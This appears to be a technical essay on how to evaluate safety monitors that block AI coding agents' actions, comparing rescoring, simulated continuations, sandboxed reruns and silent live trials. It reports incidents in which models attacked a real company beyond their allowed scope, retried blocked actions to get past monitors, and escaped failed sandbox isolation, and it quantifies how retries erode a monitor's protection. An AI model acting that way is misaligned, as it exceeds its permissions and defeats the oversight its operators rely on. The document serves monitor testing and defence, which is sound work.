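Unattended sessions have no user to ask, so in the March 2026 design, Claude Code ended such a session when it reached a limit. Under the rule in the later documentation, the action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. The incident transcripts came from unattended runs, so with the same verdicts, the twentieth block would have ended a run under the March rule but not under the later one.

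OpenAI's Codex handles repeated blocks differently. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions when Codex tries to go beyond its sandbox. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, too many denials in a row end the agent's current turn. A user can also approve one retry of a denied action, which the reviewing agent then checks again. A continuation that follows auto mode's rule would therefore poorly predict what happens in Codex.

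Retries can make a monitor less protective than its miss rate suggests. If a monitor misses 17% of harmful actions and its misses are independent, an agent that tries three times to reach the same harmful result gets at least one attempt through 43% of the time. If the monitor always gives the same verdict on all three attempts, the figure stays at 17%. The team has to let the agent respond to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

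A simple formula combines the two kinds of test. Let *m* be the share of harmful runs in which the monitor fails to block the first harmful action, and *r* the share of blocked runs in which the agent later does the harm anyway. Then

share of runs with harm = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*

If *m* is 12% and *r* is 6%, harm occurs in about 17% of runs. Rescoring gives *m*, provided the monitor hasn't blocked something earlier in the run, and continuations give *r*.

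The people who answer the prompts also affect *r*. Anthropic argues that three denials in a row would bring up a dialog, so an agent could hardly carry out an attack like those in the incidents without the user's knowledge. But a user who knows about an action may still approve it, as most testers did with clearly dangerous commands in the company's paid study. Users might be more careful with a rare prompt that follows several blocks, but the study didn't measure this.

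### Regenerating the incidents after a block

Anthropic ran a limited number of continuations from the incident transcripts, restarting each model at the point where auto mode would have blocked it. Claude Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information, without attacking new targets. The internal research model rarely tried to continue its attack. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions, and auto mode blocked it again.

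Anthropic believes that auto mode would have been broadly successful at stopping Mythos 5, because the model made only fairly simple changes after a block. But the company did not test enough to know how often the model would eventually succeed, and it does not report the number of continuations or the success rate for any of the three models. How the research model responded to a block matters less than how rarely it was blocked, which left room for serious harm between blocks.

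Restarting from a late block keeps all the earlier harmful actions in the model's context, including any that auto mode would have denied. Anthropic warns that regenerated misbehaviour may partly continue what is already in the transcript. Restarting from the first block avoids including actions that would have been denied, but Anthropic does not say which blocks it used.

Two of its other experiments suggest how to design a better test. In the one that revealed the "momentum effect", Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when its next action came right after the scope reminder, but only 55% of the time when a single turn came between them. If the effect of a denial fades as quickly, a test that covers only the next turn will make the block look more effective than it is.

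In the other experiment, Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's system in about 69% of samples from the unmodified transcript. This fell to 23% when a banner in a tool result stated that access was not permitted, and to zero when a more forceful note appeared in the user's turn. Anthropic changed both the wording and the position of the message, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but it shows that a continuation needs the exact denial that the live agent would receive. In recent versions of Claude Code, that denial is usually the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" instead of an explanation.

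Anthropic reports no continuations of harmless runs, which would show how often a false alarm ruins a task. A team could test both kinds of run as follows:

1. Run the new monitor through the recording in order and stop at the first disagreement with what happened.
2. If the new monitor blocks the action, keep the action in the transcript and replace its result with the live system's denial.
3. Let the same agent model continue, with the new monitor judging every action and the real rule counting the blocks.
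4. Stop when the agent finishes, the rule brings in a person or the run reaches a step limit.
5. Record the harm done, the number of blocks, the requests for human help and whether the agent completed the task.

The team should repeat this several times for each recording, because both the agent and the monitor can vary between runs. It also has to decide how a simulated user answers any prompts. Running the test once with a user who approves everything and once with a user who refuses everything gives a range of results.

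### Supplying tool results that nobody recorded

After a denial, as in mock replay, the agent may make calls that have no recorded results. Running those calls on the real systems could cause the harm that the test is about.

*Firefly* (2026), a system for generating training data from real tool calls, uses a simulator that relies on recorded results as far as possible. If a new call means the same as a recorded one, such as when a search term only changes from singular to plural, the simulator returns the recorded output. If the calls differ in a small detail, such as the file format, a language model adapts the recorded output. For anything else, the simulator returns an error rather than inventing a result.

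Returning an error is honest, but it can change what the agent does. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour. A replay that returns an error for every unrecorded command could therefore provoke misbehaviour that would not have occurred in the live system, and the monitor would then be tested on it.

An invented result keeps the run going but may contradict an earlier one. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reduces this problem by storing simulated calls and their results, so the simulator can give the same answer to an equivalent call later. In its training runs, the whole store fits in the simulator's prompt because 16 runs of about ten calls each produce at most about 160 entries.

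The simulator also needs the right starting state. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checked simulated versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark against 50 real interactions, half of which had failed. A simulated tool can fail because it lacks a particular user's ID, so the researchers rebuilt the starting state for each interaction. On two measures of text similarity, the simulated responses scored about three times as high as those of a baseline that returned generic errors. The test measures how well the simulated tools work with the correct state, which a team with incomplete recordings may be unable to rebuild.

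After an action is blocked, a recorded result can be wrong even if the new agent runs exactly the same command as the original. Suppose the original agent deleted the remote branches and then listed them. If the new agent runs the same list command after its deletion was denied, the recorded result will show that the branches are gone, and the agent may conclude that the deletion worked. A simulator should therefore start from the state at the moment of the block, and reuse a later recorded result only if the blocked action could not have affected it.

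### OpenAI's tool simulator

Williams and colleagues built a more elaborate simulator to extend their forecasts of misbehaviour from chat to coding agents. They randomly selected about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees from those for which the complete state of the code was available. A run can include hundreds of tool calls. The simulator is a language model with four aids, and the last column shows how each would work after a block.

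| Aid | What it provides | Limit after a block |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcript | The same result for an identical call and a plausible one for a similar call | Later results may depend on the blocked action |
| Codebase from the time of the run, in an isolated container | Real output from commands that need no network or other outside state | It leaves out systems such as the server that stores the remote branches |
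| Database of past tool calls and results | Examples of what a tool's output looks like | The examples come from other conversations |
| Read-only access to network services | Information about what a network call would probably have returned | The service may have changed, and any write still has to be simulated |

The original transcript also lets the simulator reproduce temporary faults, such as a lost connection. But Williams and colleagues point out that the transcript becomes less useful when the new agent takes a substantially different path.

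To measure realism, they gave a GPT-5.4 discriminator the shared beginning of a run and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and had it pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Guessing would give 50%, so with all four aids the discriminator could no longer distinguish the versions overall. Every aid tested helped on its own, and combining them helped more.

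This is good evidence that the aids remove obvious signs of simulation, but a convincing result can still be false. If the simulator invents a plausible list of branches, a discriminator that has never seen the repository cannot detect that the names are wrong. An agent might then delete a branch that doesn't exist, and the monitor would judge an action that could not have occurred.

An average near 50% can also hide large differences between cases. If the discriminator chose the simulated version 10% of the time for network commands and 90% of the time for file edits, with equal numbers of each, the average would still be 50%. Separate results for each kind of tool would show whether this was happening.

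The comparison also changed the agent model along with the source of the tool results. GPT-5.4 wrote the real turns, but GPT-5.5 wrote the simulated ones, so a discriminator biased toward GPT-5.5's style might overlook faults in the tool results. The simulator was also GPT-5.4, so it may share blind spots with the discriminator. Williams and colleagues improved the prompts for both over eight rounds, which made the test harder to pass but also fitted the simulator to that discriminator. A different model, or a person who knows the codebase, would be a more independent check.

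Comparing behaviour is more relevant to monitors than comparing appearance. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own recorded runs with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in the real runs. A monitor team could also compare the monitor's scores. If the monitor flags 2% of real turns and 5% of simulated ones by the same model, the simulator is changing either the agent's behaviour or the text the monitor reads.

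None of these tests insert a block into the run. To test that case, a team can take recordings in which a live monitor blocked an action, hide everything after the denial, and compare simulated continuations with what the agent did next. This requires many recordings because each one shows only one real response.

### Running the whole task in a sandbox

A team can run the task from the beginning in an isolated environment where the monitor can block actions, instead of continuing a recording. All the earlier actions in the transcript are then the agent's own, and the agent responds to each denial during the run. If the environment runs real software, most tool results are also real.

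This takes much more time and work than rescoring. The seven runs in Anthropic's incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so repeating even one 20 times would take at least 200 hours of agent time. The team also has to rebuild whatever the agent used, including any outside services.

The isolation can also fail, as it did in those incidents. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to check the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that the task can be solved. Agents often look for other ways to reach their goal when a target is offline or a task is impossible. A missing service in a sandbox can therefore raise the rate of misbehaviour, as an artificial error does in a simulated continuation.

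### Silent live trials

In a silent live trial, the new monitor scores real actions as they happen but cannot block them. Security teams already introduce new rules this way. The security software company Wazuh recommends collecting results and then adjusting the rules before enforcing them. It considers blocking legitimate work as harmful as missing an attack. ShadowAudit's *Observe Mode Rollout* describes the same sequence for AI agents, with a tool that logs every decision and blocks nothing.

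A silent trial uses current agents, tasks and tools, so it avoids the problem of old recordings. It can also reveal practical faults, such as a monitor that responds too slowly. Since the new monitor doesn't protect anything during the trial, the existing one should keep blocking.

The trial has the same limitation as rescoring, because the agent never receives the new monitor's denials. After an action goes ahead that the new monitor would have blocked, the rest of the session shows what happened without that block. Later flags are still useful for checking the monitor's judgement, but they can't show how many retries or requests for help its blocks would cause.

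A silent trial is slow when harm is rare. To find harm that both monitors missed, the team has to read a sample of the actions that neither flagged.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Cost | Safety | What it measures best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | Monitor calls only | No agent acts | The first block and the harm before it | Shows nothing that follows from a block |
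| Simulated continuation | Calls to the agent, monitor and simulator | Safe if the simulator cannot change real systems | Responses to a denial | Tool results may be plausible but wrong |
| Sandboxed rerun | A full environment and full runs | Depends on the isolation | Harm, retries and task completion over a whole run | The environment may differ from real use |
| Silent live trial | An extra monitor call per action, plus labelling | Real actions go ahead unless the old monitor blocks them | False alarms and first blocks in current use | The agent never responds to the new monitor |

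For a live monitor, it makes sense to rescore the whole archive first, because this takes little compute and finds the first block in every run. The team can then use simulated tools to continue a sample of the blocked runs, including both false alarms and correct blocks. It can save sandboxed reruns for the most serious cases and those where simulators give different outcomes. A silent trial fits just before release, when the team still needs to learn how the monitor handles current traffic.

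None of the four fully measures the work a monitor creates for people, which depends on how they use it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions with auto mode as under the previous default. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included a denial, but not all of those sessions needed a person, because the agent often continues on its own after a denial. Claw Times reported an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which the agent found a safer path after four of seven rejected actions and stopped for the user after the other three.

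Comparing users who chose a monitor with those who did not can also mislead. Anthropic reports that, within business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). But those people may already have been giving their agents more work. A team can avoid this bias by running a silent trial, then turning on blocking for a random half of sessions and measuring the monitor's effect on finished tasks and human interruptions.
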